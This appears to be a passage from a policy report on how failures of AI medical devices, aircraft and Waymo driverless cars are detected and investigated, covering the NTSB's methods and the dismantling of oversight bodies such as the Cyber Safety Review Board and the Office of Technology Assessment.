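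After authorisation, manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused or contributed to. They must also report a malfunction if a repeat would likely kill or seriously injure someone. The usual deadline is 30 days, or 5 days when urgent action is needed to protect public health. The reports go into a public database called MAUDE.

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined MAUDE reports for 823 AI-enabled devices and found 943 from 2010 to 2023. Two products accounted for 594 of them. One identifies microbes in laboratory samples, and the other measures blood sugar through a phone app. These counts don't show that the two products were the most dangerous, because MAUDE does not record how often people use a device, and their manufacturers may simply have been more careful about reporting.

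The reports also lack facts an investigator would need. None of the 943 gave the location of the event, and 32% had no date. In 73%, it was unclear whether the person reporting was a health professional, compared with 43% of reports on medical devices in general. Location matters especially for AI, because a system that works well in one hospital may do badly in another with different patients.

Researchers also cannot rely on the category assigned to a report. Manufacturers classified 857 of the events as malfunctions, 84 as injuries and 2 as deaths. The text of both death reports indicated that the device was not to blame. One injury report concerned a heart test that had missed a patient's disease, but the company later found that a human analyst had made the mistake. A system for monitoring patients' heart signals had only two reports, but in both cases it had failed to send emergency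 alerts to the right people.

### How often manufacturers recall the devices

Recalls of the same products record corrections, not just suspicions. Recalled software may stay in hospitals, because the manufacturer can sometimes correct it there. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched the 950 authorised devices to the FDA's recall records and found 182 recalls affecting 60 devices (6.3%). Errors in diagnosis or measurement led to 109 of the recalls.

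About 43% of the recalls came within a year of the device's clearance, roughly twice the share for all 510(k) devices. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjustment for company type, medical specialty and clearance period. The odds were 5.9 times as high for products of publicly traded companies. The study cannot show that missing validation caused the faults. But if early tests on patients would have revealed some of them, those faults were not detectable only in deployment, and better testing before release could have prevented harm.

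Correction was often slow. When the study ended in November 2024, 108 of the 182 recalls were still unresolved, and 20 had been open for more than three years. The count leaves out software updates that manufacturers did not label as recalls, so it may miss many ordinary repairs.

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 devices until the end of August 2024, by which time manufacturers had recalled 43 of them. The median time from authorisation to recall was 458 days, or about 15 months, so more than half of the recalls fell within the 18 months that a commission might have. As with the cancer drugs, the true median is probably longer, because many of the devices were recent.

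Ren and colleagues also searched for earlier signs of trouble in MAUDE and in safety notices from the regulators of 18 European countries. They found none in either source for 22 of the 43 recalled devices, though they searched by matching product and company names and may have missed some reports. About half of the recalls apparently had no public warning beforehand, so the faults behind them must have come to light in some other way, such as the manufacturers' own checks or private complaints from hospitals. An outside body that watched only the public databases would have had little chance of finding those faults first.

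Of the 16 devices that appeared in both sources, 8 had a recall, compared with 22 of the 826 that appeared in neither, so reports were a useful sign when they existed. Problems with how people used a device had one of the strongest associations with recalls, although the estimate was very uncertain. Software that formed part of a physical device had a recall rate of 12%, compared with 2% for software sold alone. The difference may be due to mechanical faults, or to companies being able to repair standalone software without calling it a recall.

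### Why injury reports miss drift and unequal accuracy

More complete forms would not solve the whole problem, because many AI errors are not visible in a single patient. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that predicts an 80% chance of disease. If the patient turns out to be healthy, the prediction may still have been reasonable, since one in five such patients should be healthy. But if the device gives 80% to each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, its predictions are too high.

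Unequal accuracy is hard to detect for the same reason. Suppose a tool that checks photographs for skin cancer misses far more cases among people with darker skin.

| Patients who have cancer | Number | Cancers found | Cancers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter skin | 900 | 828 (92%) | 72 (8%) |
| Darker skin | 100 | 72 (72%) | 28 (28%) |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 900 (90%) | 100 (10%) |

A manufacturer could truthfully advertise 90% accuracy in finding cancers. As with biased screening of job applicants, the difference appears only when someone compares the groups, which here requires a record of each patient's skin colour and eventual diagnosis. An injury report on one of the 28 patients would not cover the other 27 or the 72 successes.

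Drift is a decline in performance as conditions change after release. The mix of patients may change, for example when a hospital starts to serve an older population. The relationship between patients' characteristics and the disease may also change, so that a pattern the system learned in training no longer indicates the same thing. In both cases the software can be working as designed, so there may be no malfunction to report.

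A hospital that sees 20 patients with a certain cancer each year might have an AI tool that used to find 90% of the cancers but now finds only 80%. The expected number of missed cases would have risen from two a year to four. Even if the tool had not declined, the hospital would miss four or more cases in about one year out of eight, so its staff would have little reason for alarm. As with Vioxx, the harm would be easy to see only in combined records, because across 100 such hospitals missed cases would rise from about 200 a year to 400, which chance could not plausibly explain.

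Doctors may also quietly stop using a tool they find unhelpful. Babic and colleagues point out that nobody has a reason to report this as an adverse event, so neither the regulator nor other hospitals learn that the tool has failed.

One proposal is for manufacturers to send the FDA an update every three months if the training data or the conditions of use have changed substantially, and to check whether their devices give different results for similar patients. Labels could also list the groups on which a manufacturer tested its product. These proposals would help, but a manufacturer may not know that a hospital's patients have changed, and it may never learn their final diagnoses. Somebody also has to collect outcomes from the hospitals.

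Sentinel's method could be adapted to this work, but its current data are not enough. Insurance claims rarely record which version of an AI tool examined a scan or what result it gave. To measure missed cancers, analysts would need that result, the doctor's decision and the diagnosis that followed, all linked to the same patient.

Lee and colleagues suggest another remedy, in which a product's clearance would expire on a set date unless the manufacturer supplied data confirming that it worked. The company, rather than an overstretched regulator, would then suffer if nobody did the follow-up.

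### FDA policy on real-world monitoring in 2026

At the end of 2026 the FDA had no final guidance on how manufacturers should monitor AI-enabled devices in general use. Its January 2025 draft warned that performance "may change or degrade over time" and said manufacturers should generally have a plan for monitoring it (quoted in HealthExec, *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices*). The FDA put the final version on its lower-priority list for fiscal 2026, then moved it to the top list for fiscal 2027 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). Even final guidance would not bind manufacturers.

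The FDA has made more progress on device updates. In August 2025 it issued final guidance on plans in which manufacturers describe future changes to an AI-enabled device. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, provided the device stays safe and effective, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. This makes devices easier to repair, but more changes will reach patients without a new review, which increases the need for monitoring.

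In 2025 the FDA also asked for advice on measuring how AI-enabled medical devices perform in real use. It acknowledged that tests on old data or fixed benchmarks do not predict well how a device will behave in changing conditions, according to RAPS's *FDA seeks input on evaluating AI-enabled medical devices*. Manufacturers, including the medical technology company Olympus, replied that they could monitor performance with their existing systems for handling complaints and faults, according to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*. Using these systems would avoid duplicate paperwork, but complaints are a poor way to find drift that no individual user can see.

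The American Hospital Association asked the FDA to concentrate on higher-risk devices and to consider the costs for rural hospitals and hospitals that serve poor patients, according to the trade magazine 24x7. Cost is a serious problem because a system that covers only large, wealthy hospitals could miss the places where an AI tool is most likely to be used on patients unlike those in its training data.

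Some medical AI is outside these arrangements. The law firm Greenberg Traurig explains that software supporting a clinician's decisions does not count as a device if it meets certain conditions, such as not analysing medical images. Its makers therefore have no duty to file device reports. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. Its questions included how to monitor these devices after release. The paper received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, and the FDA plans to draft guidance in fiscal 2027. Britain has set up a temporary commission to advise on regulating AI in healthcare.

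The most concrete American step is an FDA contract with ECRI, a non-profit that studies healthcare safety, to monitor how AI-enabled devices perform in real use, which ECRI (2026) announced on 3 December 2026. Yesil reports that ECRI will recruit hospitals until March 2027, analyse 12 months of data and publish the results on dashboards open to the public. The programme could provide the combined records that individual injury reports lack. However, it relies on hospitals that agree to take part, and these may be better than average at managing AI.

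ECRI has also opened its existing network for reporting medical-device problems to errors involving AI. In August 2026 ECRI asked hospitals and clinicians across the country to submit cases, which it investigates and discusses with the people who sent them. Reporting is voluntary, so these errors are likely to be under-reported, as problems with medicines are.

ECRI cannot order a manufacturer to correct a device, and a warning on a dashboard may take months to reach the FDA's enforcement staff. Hospitals can act sooner by switching a tool off. Marcus Schabacker, ECRI's chief executive, urged them to decide who has the authority to switch off a tool before they start using it, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA to track how AI* (2026).

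## How accident investigators handle aircraft and driverless cars

Airlines must cooperate with the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), whereas hospitals can choose whether to join ECRI's programme. The NTSB investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States and selected accidents on roads, railways, waterways and pipelines. Its recent cases include driverless cars, so it is one of the few standing bodies with experience of investigating AI in public use.

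### From notification to recommendations

An aircraft operator must notify the NTSB immediately of any accident and of certain serious incidents, such as a failure of the flight controls. The board has investigators on call at all hours. In a major case it sends a team of specialists, often joined by one of the five board members, who speaks to the press.

The team first secures evidence that might disappear. Investigators can inspect wreckage, demand records and compel testimony. Airliners carry two recorders, one for flight data such as speed and altitude and one for cockpit sounds. The NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* reports that staff finished extracting data from 529 recorders and other electronic devices that year.

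Without a recording, investigators may never learn why an accident happened. In October 2024 a speeding streetcar in Massachusetts passed a double red signal and derailed. It had no camera facing the operator, so the NTSB could not determine why the operator had failed to stop. The transit authority began installing cameras on all its streetcars in April 2025.

The NTSB chooses organisations with useful technical knowledge to take part in an investigation as "parties". These are typically the manufacturer, the operator and the regulator, and their experts help to gather and interpret the facts. Lawyers and insurers cannot represent a party. Parties may submit their own conclusions, but NTSB staff write the analysis and, in major cases, the board members vote on it.

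This arrangement gives a small agency access to the engineers who know the equipment best. But the engineers' employers may be sued over the accident, which gives those companies a reason to favour a convenient explanation. The main protection against this bias is that the parties have conflicting interests. An airline, for example, can challenge a manufacturer that blames the pilots.

The board then determines the probable cause, which usually goes beyond the part that broke. In January 2024 a panel covering an unused exit blew out of a Boeing 737-9 shortly after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Investigators found that four bolts were missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft. The board traced this to Boeing's failure to train, guide and supervise the workers who removed and refitted parts. It also found that the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), contributed by failing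 to make Boeing correct repeated lapses of this kind. The investigation took 17 months and led to 19 new recommendations.

Each recommendation goes to an organisation that can carry it out. The NTSB can issue urgent ones before finishing its investigation, and the transportation secretary has 90 days to respond to those addressed to the department. Staff classify each reply as acceptable or unacceptable. In 2025 they reviewed 132 replies and held 62 meetings about recommendations. British inquiries usually close before they could follow up on their recommendations in this way.

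### Why the board neither regulates nor assigns fault

Congress created the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) in 1967 as part of the new Department of Transportation and made it independent in 1974. The department writes safety rules and employs inspectors, and either may have contributed to an accident. If the department's Federal Aviation Administration had investigated the bolts missing from the Boeing 737 door plug that blew out in 2024, it would have had to judge its own supervision of Boeing.

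The NTSB has no authority to write rules or penalise those who break them, according to its *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026). It can therefore criticise a regulator without having to defend rules of its own.

Assigning legal fault could also make evidence harder to obtain. A mechanic who expected the board's report to decide a lawsuit would have more reason to stay silent. Federal law bars people from using the report as evidence in a civil claim for damages, although lawyers can use many of the underlying facts. The board may cite a company's failure in its probable cause, as it did with Boeing, but courts decide who owes compensation and prosecutors decide whether to bring charges.

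### What the board achieves with 416 people

The NTSB takes on more than 1,300 new domestic cases a year, about three per employee, counting those who do not investigate accidents. Staff complete most reports without a vote by the board members, who adopted 18 of the 1,436 issued in 2025.

| Measure | Latest figure |
|---|---|
| Investigation reports, 2025 | 1,436, up 18% on 2024 |
| Domestic investigations for which staff travelled to the scene, 2025 | 242 |
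| New recommendations, 2025 | 131, including 14 urgent ones |
| Recommendations closed, 2025 | 113 with acceptable action, 12 without |
| Employees, September 2025 | 416, down from 445 in fiscal 2024 |
| Regular annual funding | $145 million |

Since 1967 the NTSB has closed more than 13,000 recommendations, and recipients have carried out 82% of them. The Thirlwall Inquiry found that only about one in five recommendations from earlier British inquiries had been adopted. Part of the difference may come from what the NTSB asks for, since an airline can change a checklist more easily than a government can reorganise a health service. But the board also stays in contact with recipients for years and keeps a public record of their replies.

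The 82% excludes recommendations that are still open, so a regulator can resist one for decades without lowering the figure. At the end of 2025, transport agencies and the Coast Guard had given unacceptable responses to 197 open recommendations. The FAA accounted for 60 of these, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, accounted for 62.

The board also brings about changes without formal recommendations. It recorded 356 such changes in 2025, including the cameras on the Massachusetts streetcars. A company that takes part in an investigation can start repairs as soon as it sees the evidence, long before the final report.

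### The Washington collision

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard both aircraft. The jet was about to land on a runway whose approach path crossed a helicopter route, and the path and the route were too close together.

The FAA already had records of how often aircraft came close to each other near the airport. After the collision, the NTSB counted 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 when an airliner and a helicopter there were less than one nautical mile apart horizontally and less than 400 feet apart vertically. That was about one for every 62 of the roughly 944,000 airline flights in that period. Many were probably lawful and uneventful, because controllers often let helicopter pilots keep clear of other aircraft by sight. But in 85 cases, about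 two a month, the aircraft were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically.

Each of those 85 encounters was a possible near miss, and someone could have found the pattern before the collision without new equipment or legal powers. The NTSB did not find it either, because most of its investigations begin with an accident. Even with a permanent investigation board, therefore, someone still needs to search routine data.

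On 7 March 2025, 37 days after the collision, the board issued two urgent recommendations to separate helicopters from aircraft using that runway, and the transportation secretary acted on them immediately. It finished the investigation in early 2026 with 74 findings and 50 recommendations. The Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Chair Testifies Before Senate Commerce Committee on DCA Crash Investigation* summarises the probable cause as a combination of the route's position, an overloaded control tower and the Army's failure to warn its pilots about instrument errors.

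The most disputed recommendation concerned ADS-B In, a system that receives position broadcasts from other aircraft and warns pilots of nearby traffic. Most aircraft in busy US airspace must already broadcast their position, but the FAA does not require them to receive other aircraft's broadcasts. The NTSB (2026) simulated the collision and found that ADS-B In would have warned the jet's crew 59 seconds before impact and again at 35 seconds. The board had made similar recommendations several times over two decades, including after a fatal mid-air collision in Alaska in 2019.

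The FAA had never adopted the recommendation, so the dispute moved to Congress. In December 2025 the Senate unanimously passed the ROTOR Act, which would require ADS-B In. Some House members objected to the cost for owners of small aircraft. Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, replied that a portable receiver could cost as little as $400, although equipping an airliner costs about $50,000.

A rival House bill, the ALERT Act, left out the general requirement. In February 2026 the NTSB's board members told House leaders that they could not support the bill, and the agency published a comparison of the bill with its own recommendations. House members consulted the NTSB and revised the text. In its *Statement from the National Transportation Safety Board* (2026), issued in March, the board said the new version would address its recommendations once agencies had carried out the required actions.

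The two chambers still had to reconcile their bills. In November, negotiators agreed on the ADS-B In requirement but not on the rules for military aircraft (Walsh, *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate*, 2026). They announced a full agreement on 7 December 2026. The deal sets a 2031 deadline for the equipment and requires reviews of helicopter routes (Walsh, *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements*, 2026). It also covers military aircraft, except on special high-security missions (JC Post, *Moran celebrates safety reform deal to prevent another DC midair collision*, 2026). Congress still has to pass the compromise.

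If it does, the requirement will take full effect about six years after the collision, which is slow for a problem the board had identified long before. But the NTSB had staff in place to compare each draft with the evidence, whereas members of the 9/11 Commission had to raise private money to continue their work.

### The 737 MAX and the forecast of more crashes

The FAA had an estimate of the danger posed by the Boeing 737 MAX and the power to ground it. On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. A faulty sensor had repeatedly activated software called MCAS, which pushed the aircraft's nose down. In early November the FAA issued an emergency directive telling pilots how to respond, while Boeing worked on new software.

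That December, FAA staff estimated that about 15 more aircraft would crash over the life of the fleet if nobody corrected the fault. They assumed the fleet would reach 4,800 aircraft and last 45 years. The House transportation committee made the estimate public a year later.

The FAA let the MAX keep flying. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after the same software activated, and 157 people died. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after many other countries had.

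A forecast of 15 crashes over the whole life of a fleet can imply little danger in the next few months, even though the total sounds like an obvious reason to ground the aircraft. If each of the 4,800 aircraft flies for 30 years, the forecast amounts to 15 crashes in 144,000 aircraft-years, or one in every 9,600. About 300 aircraft were flying in the four and a half months between the two accidents, and they accumulated about 110 aircraft-years. At that rate, the chance of a crash in that period would have been about 1%.

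A crash happened, which suggests that the true risk was much higher than the estimate. One likely reason is that pilots found the fault harder to handle than Boeing had expected. In September 2019 the NTSB reported that Boeing had tested how pilots responded to the software's movements without reproducing all the alarms that a failed sensor could set off. Any forecast that relied on pilots responding correctly would have been too optimistic.

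Indonesia led the Lion Air investigation because the accident happened there, and the NTSB assisted because Boeing had built the aircraft in the United States. Neither investigation board could ground the worldwide fleet. A faster investigation would have helped only if it had led the FAA or another regulator to act. The FAA already had a forecast of more deaths but considered a warning to pilots sufficient until the permanent repair was ready.

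### Crash reports from driverless cars

Car manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and NHTSA does not approve designs before sale. NHTSA investigates defects that appear in use and can order a recall, although most companies begin one voluntarily. It has also created a special reporting duty for automated driving.

NHTSA's Standing General Order of June 2021 requires companies to report certain crashes in which an automated system was operating within 30 seconds of impact. It covers driverless systems, which need no human at the wheel, and driver-assistance systems, which steer and control speed while a person supervises. Companies do not have to decide whether the system caused the crash. NHTSA publishes much of the data, but companies can keep parts of their reports confidential.

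NHTSA relaxed its crash-reporting order in an amendment that took effect in June 2025. Companies now have five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes. They no longer have to report a crash involving driver assistance just because a vehicle was towed. For driverless cars, monthly reports of minor crashes now cover only those with at least $1,000 of property damage. These changes reduce paperwork, but they also exclude some less serious crashes from the reports, and a pattern might first appear in those crashes.

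The order does not require companies to report how far their vehicles drive, so the reports alone are not enough to calculate a crash rate. It also concerns crashes, so a dangerous manoeuvre that ends without one may not have to be reported, as happened when cars operated by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, began passing stopped school buses.

### Who noticed the Waymo violations

American drivers must generally stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arms, because children may be crossing the road. According to Waymo's recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the fault appeared with a software release dated 20 August 2025. Waymo's cars had long included a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. A car that had stopped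 for a school bus could then calculate that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on while children were still getting on or off.

| Date | What happened | Who found it or acted |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | New software in wide use | Waymo |
| 22 September | First violation later linked to the fault | Waymo's monitoring |
| 17 October | Preliminary investigation opened | NHTSA, after a media report |
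| 30 October | Decision to release a repair early | Waymo |
| 5–17 November | Repair installed on all affected cars | Waymo |
| By 24 November | 19 violations documented in Austin, Texas | School district, from bus cameras |
| 10 December | Recall of 3,067 vehicles filed | Waymo |
| 23 January 2026 | Investigation opened | NTSB |
| 6 November 2026 | Investigation into whether the recall worked | NHTSA |

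Waymo found its first known case through its own monitoring. NHTSA learned of the problem from a video taken in Atlanta, which is also dated 22 September and may show the same event. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) lists one incident, from a media report, and none from the manufacturer. NHTSA judged that there had probably been others, because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

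The news from Atlanta led school police in Austin to check their own records. The district had put cameras on all its buses in 2016 to catch drivers who passed them illegally. Its assistant police chief, Travis Pickford, told FOX 7 Austin that no bus driver had reported the Waymo cars (*Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*). Officers found the violations, and saw how dangerous some were, by reviewing the video.

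The fines Waymo was paying gave it another source of information. The district issued 25 tickets between August 2025 and March 2026, and Pickford told The Texas Tribune (2026) that Waymo had paid every one on time. Each ticket was outside evidence that something was wrong, but someone had to pass it to the engineers and count it with the others.

Waymo's filing links 12 tickets, issued between 25 September and 14 November, to the fault. At two million miles a week, that is about one ticket per 1.2 million miles. At that rate, an ordinary road test of 100,000 miles would have had a 92% chance of finding no violations. The true rate of violations was higher because not every school bus has a camera. A test that concentrated on school buses could have found the problem much sooner.

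### Why the recall did not end the violations

Waymo moved quickly at first, starting to install the repair 44 days after the first violation and reaching every affected car 12 days later. It could do this because it owned the cars and could update them remotely. But the recall formally began after the update was complete, so filing it required no further work on the cars.

Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop driving during two four-hour periods each school day, when school buses were busiest. Waymo disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk and refused. On 24 November, the head of NHTSA's defects office asked in an email whether the company would pause, whether it had repaired the software and whether it planned a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). The city could not impose a pause because a 2017 state law barred cities from regulating driverless cars.

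Waymo argued that the update had made its cars better than human drivers at stopping for school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), but the district had already reported five more violations. In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses and a car park for a four-hour test. The district told School Transportation News that two or three more violations followed (*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*). The test targeted the known problem but had not reproduced everything that could go wrong on the road.

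One later violation had a different cause. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how an empty Waymo car stopped for an Austin school bus on the morning of 12 January. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan a question asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt.

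The November repair changed how the software weighed staying out of a bus's way. It could not correct a mistaken answer from a remote assistant hundreds of miles away. To prevent a repeat, Waymo might have to change what assistants see, how they are trained, or whether the car accepts an answer that contradicts its own sensors. The NTSB can consider all of these changes because it examines the whole operation.

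Waymo's explanation may account for the 12 tickets in its filing but not for others. The Austin district's count began in August, in the first week of the school year, several weeks before the new software release was in wide use.

The comparison with human drivers is also unresolved. Austin had mailed more than 6,700 school-bus tickets since August 2025, nearly all for vehicles driven by people, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. On 12 January, five other vehicles passed the same bus. Nobody can say whether Waymo cars or other cars broke the law more often without knowing how often each met stopped buses. Pickford pointed out that human drivers rarely reoffend after a ticket. A ticket for a Waymo car doesn't change how it drives unless the company changes the software, and every car with the same release may repeat the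 mistake.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new investigation, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall fixed the problem and what caused the later violations. Most of the reported incidents came after Waymo had finished installing the repair, according to *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026). Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus tickets since March, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026). This may mean that later changes worked, but that period includes the summer holidays, and tickets depend on cameras and police.

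A commission that closed when Waymo filed the recall would have recorded a successful correction. NHTSA could still check whether the correction had worked, but it took almost 11 months to open that investigation, even though the district had reported new violations before Waymo filed. The NTSB's preliminary account, published in March, did not identify a probable cause.

NHTSA, a permanent regulator, has also handled other faults in the same cars. In May 2026 Waymo filed a recall because its cars might slow down but not stop for flooded lanes on faster roads, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Another recall covered cars that could enter closed construction zones on freeways and continue at speed. Waymo restricted freeway driving while it developed a remedy, according to NHTSA's acknowledgement of that recall. The company had refused to adopt this kind of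 temporary limit around Austin's schools.

### What carries over to general-purpose AI

The operator of an AI system that writes, programs or carries out office tasks can keep a log, like an aircraft's flight recorder, of the model version, its instructions, the information it received and every action it took. With this log and access to the same model, investigators could rerun the situation many times, which is impossible after an air crash. If an AI agent deleted a customer's files and repeated the mistake in 30 of 1,000 reruns, they could estimate the failure rate in that situation at about 3%. They could then test a proposed fix in the same way.

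Investigators depend on someone having kept the right records. Aviation rules set what a recorder must store and for how long, but even these rules can fall short. The cockpit recorder on the Boeing that lost its exit panel kept only two hours of sound, and later noise recorded over the accident. AI companies mostly decide for themselves what to keep. Their logs may also contain customers' secrets or medical details, so an investigator would need rules on confidentiality. Such rules exist in aviation, where the NTSB may publish relevant parts of a cockpit transcript but not the sound recording.

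Exposure is harder to measure for general-purpose AI than for aircraft or driverless cars. A flight has a beginning and an end, and the 15,214 close encounters at Washington's airport amounted to one for every 62 flights. For Waymo, the unit was miles driven. AI has no equally natural unit, because a conversation may contain one question or several hundred, and an agent may work for a minute or a day. A useful rate would have to be based on counts of comparable tasks, such as medical questions answered or payments made, and the company operating the model usually holds those figures.

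Aircraft accidents are also hard to miss. People know when and where a crash happened and usually who was hurt, so a law can require someone to report it. The school-bus violations were less visible because nobody crashed, and Austin discovered their scale only because it had its own cameras. Outside records could serve the same purpose for AI. A bank that kept its own log of what an AI agent did to its accounts would not have to rely on the developer's version of events.

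The NTSB's practice of including outside parties in its investigations would need some adjustment for AI. Boeing, an airline, a pilots' union and the FAA can all examine the same aircraft and challenge each other's explanations. In an AI case, the developer may be the only party that understands the model, so an investigation board would need more experts of its own. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel that reviewed major cyberattacks, drew on the NTSB's example, and legislators have proposed an investigation board for AI.

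Such a board would suit failures with a clear time, place and victim, such as an agent breaking into another company's network. It would be poor at discovering slow harms such as biased screening of job applicants, because detecting them requires routinely comparing many decisions. If a comparison revealed a pattern, the board could then examine the system to find the cause.

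## How standing bodies are closed, weakened or captured

The United States set up a board to investigate digital failures, and it operated for less than three years. A standing body can lose its members, its quorum, its budget or its separate place within a larger agency. Even if it keeps all of these, it can gradually adopt the industry's view of its work.

### The Cyber Safety Review Board

President Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2021, and its first members took their seats in February 2022. Its members, a mix of senior officials and outside experts, reviewed major cyber incidents and recommended improvements. They completed three reviews, including one of a flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of software, and one of Lapsus$, a group that had hacked large companies using simple methods.

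The third review examined how hackers linked to China read the email of senior American officials in 2023. The hackers took about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone, according to Brookings' *Why dismantling the PCLOB and CSRB threatens privacy and national security* (2025). The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and blamed a "cascade" of errors at Microsoft, which ran the email service. Microsoft's president accepted responsibility for every issue in the report, and its chief executive told staff to put security ahead of other priorities.

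The board achieved this without the power to compel evidence. Greene (2025), in *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?*, credits Microsoft's willingness to cooperate and warns that another company could refuse. Greene is sympathetic to the board, which he helped design and later sat on, but he is also frank about its faults. He thinks the biggest mistake was placing it so close to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps companies defend their networks.

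That mistake did damage during the board's fourth review. In December 2024 the board announced it would examine Salt Typhoon, a group linked to China that had broken into at least nine American telecommunications companies. The companies were still trying to remove the hackers, and some feared that whatever they told CISA would reach the board. Greene spent weeks assuring them it would not. An investigation board for AI could likewise make developers wary of asking the government for help if they thought a request would start an inquiry.

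The CSRB's members never finished the review. On 20 January 2025 the acting homeland security secretary ended all memberships on the department's advisory committees, according to TechTarget's *Former CSRB members largely silent on dismissal*. The Record's *Senators call on Trump admin to reinstate cyber review board* reported that he described the decision as part of "eliminating the misuse of resources". The administration left Biden's order in force but appointed no new members.

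The seats were still empty in November 2026, when Microsoft, the FAA, JPMorgan Chase and the National Security Agency had failures within days of one another. *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant* (Hanson, 2026) found that each organisation had explained its own failure, but no federal agency had published an account covering them all. Microsoft traced its outage partly to a defect it had introduced in July. Its load tests had missed the defect, partly because they focused on weaker hardware.

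A full board might not have examined these outages either. Only the president, the homeland security secretary or CISA's director could assign it an incident, and none of its three reviews concerned an accidental failure. Some Republicans also doubted that the old board should return. Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, complained that nothing prevented conflicts of interest. Many members worked in the technology industry, and Greene acknowledges that they often had to withdraw from reviews involving companies they had ties to.

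### A privacy board without a quorum

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which grew out of a recommendation by the 9/11 Commission, examines whether counterterrorism programmes respect privacy and civil liberties. Its members can read classified documents. The board has five seats and needs a quorum of three members to make decisions.

The board has shown what continuing access can achieve. After Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed in 2013 that the government was collecting records of most Americans' phone calls, the board published a clear account of the programme and its doubtful legal basis. Congress banned the bulk collection in 2015. In 2023 the board reported on Section 702, a law that let agencies collect foreigners' communications without a warrant, along with some messages to and from Americans. The board's three Democrats signed the report, and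 its two Republicans published a separate analysis.

In January 2025 President Trump removed the three Democrats, leaving one Republican, Beth Williams. The board could no longer issue its own reports, but its staff could still publish theirs. In April 2026, weeks before Section 702 was due to expire, the staff concluded that it remained valuable and that the FBI was following the rules better. They also warned that the FBI might miss threats by searching too rarely for Americans' information. The FBI made more than 57,000 of these searches in 2023, 5,518 in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026).

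The staff may have been right about the risk, but legislators in 2026 could no longer compare the arguments of members who disagreed, as they could in 2023. A critic at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, called the result "a BethCLOB report".

A president can also leave the board without a quorum by nominating nobody. Members serve six-year terms, so if the five terms expired at even intervals, a seat would become vacant about every 14 months and the board would lose its quorum after 2.4 to 3.6 years. Members may stay for up to a year after their terms end, which would delay the loss but not prevent it. The board had already spent more than a year with a single member in 2017 and 2018, without any mass dismissal.

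### The office Congress stopped funding

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to give legislators their own advice on science and technology. Six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, governed it. Its staff produced about 750 reports on subjects from missile defence to medical technology. In 1983 the staff found little evidence that lie detectors worked for screening employees, and in 1988 Congress barred most private employers from using them that way.

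Congress's Office of Technology Assessment cost about $22 million a year. After winning both chambers in the 1994 elections, Republican leaders wanted to start their spending cuts with Congress itself. Critics said that the office duplicated other work and that its reports, which often took more than a year, arrived too late to be useful. Some conservatives also remembered its scepticism about President Reagan's missile defence programme. Amo Houghton, a Republican representative, led an effort to save it, but Congress provided only enough money to shut it down. It closed in September 1995.

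Congress never repealed the law that created the office, so reviving it would take only money and appointments. The House voted for $6 million to restart it in 2019, but the Senate did not agree. Congress's audit agency has taken over some of the office's work. The office's equal party balance had not protected it, because a simple majority could remove its whole budget in an annual spending bill.

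### The nuclear data office and Davis-Besse

On 24 September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and cooling water escaped from the reactor. The instruments misleadingly indicated too much water in the system, so the operators cut back the emergency cooling. They found the open valve after about 20 minutes and isolated it. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and the fuel was undamaged.

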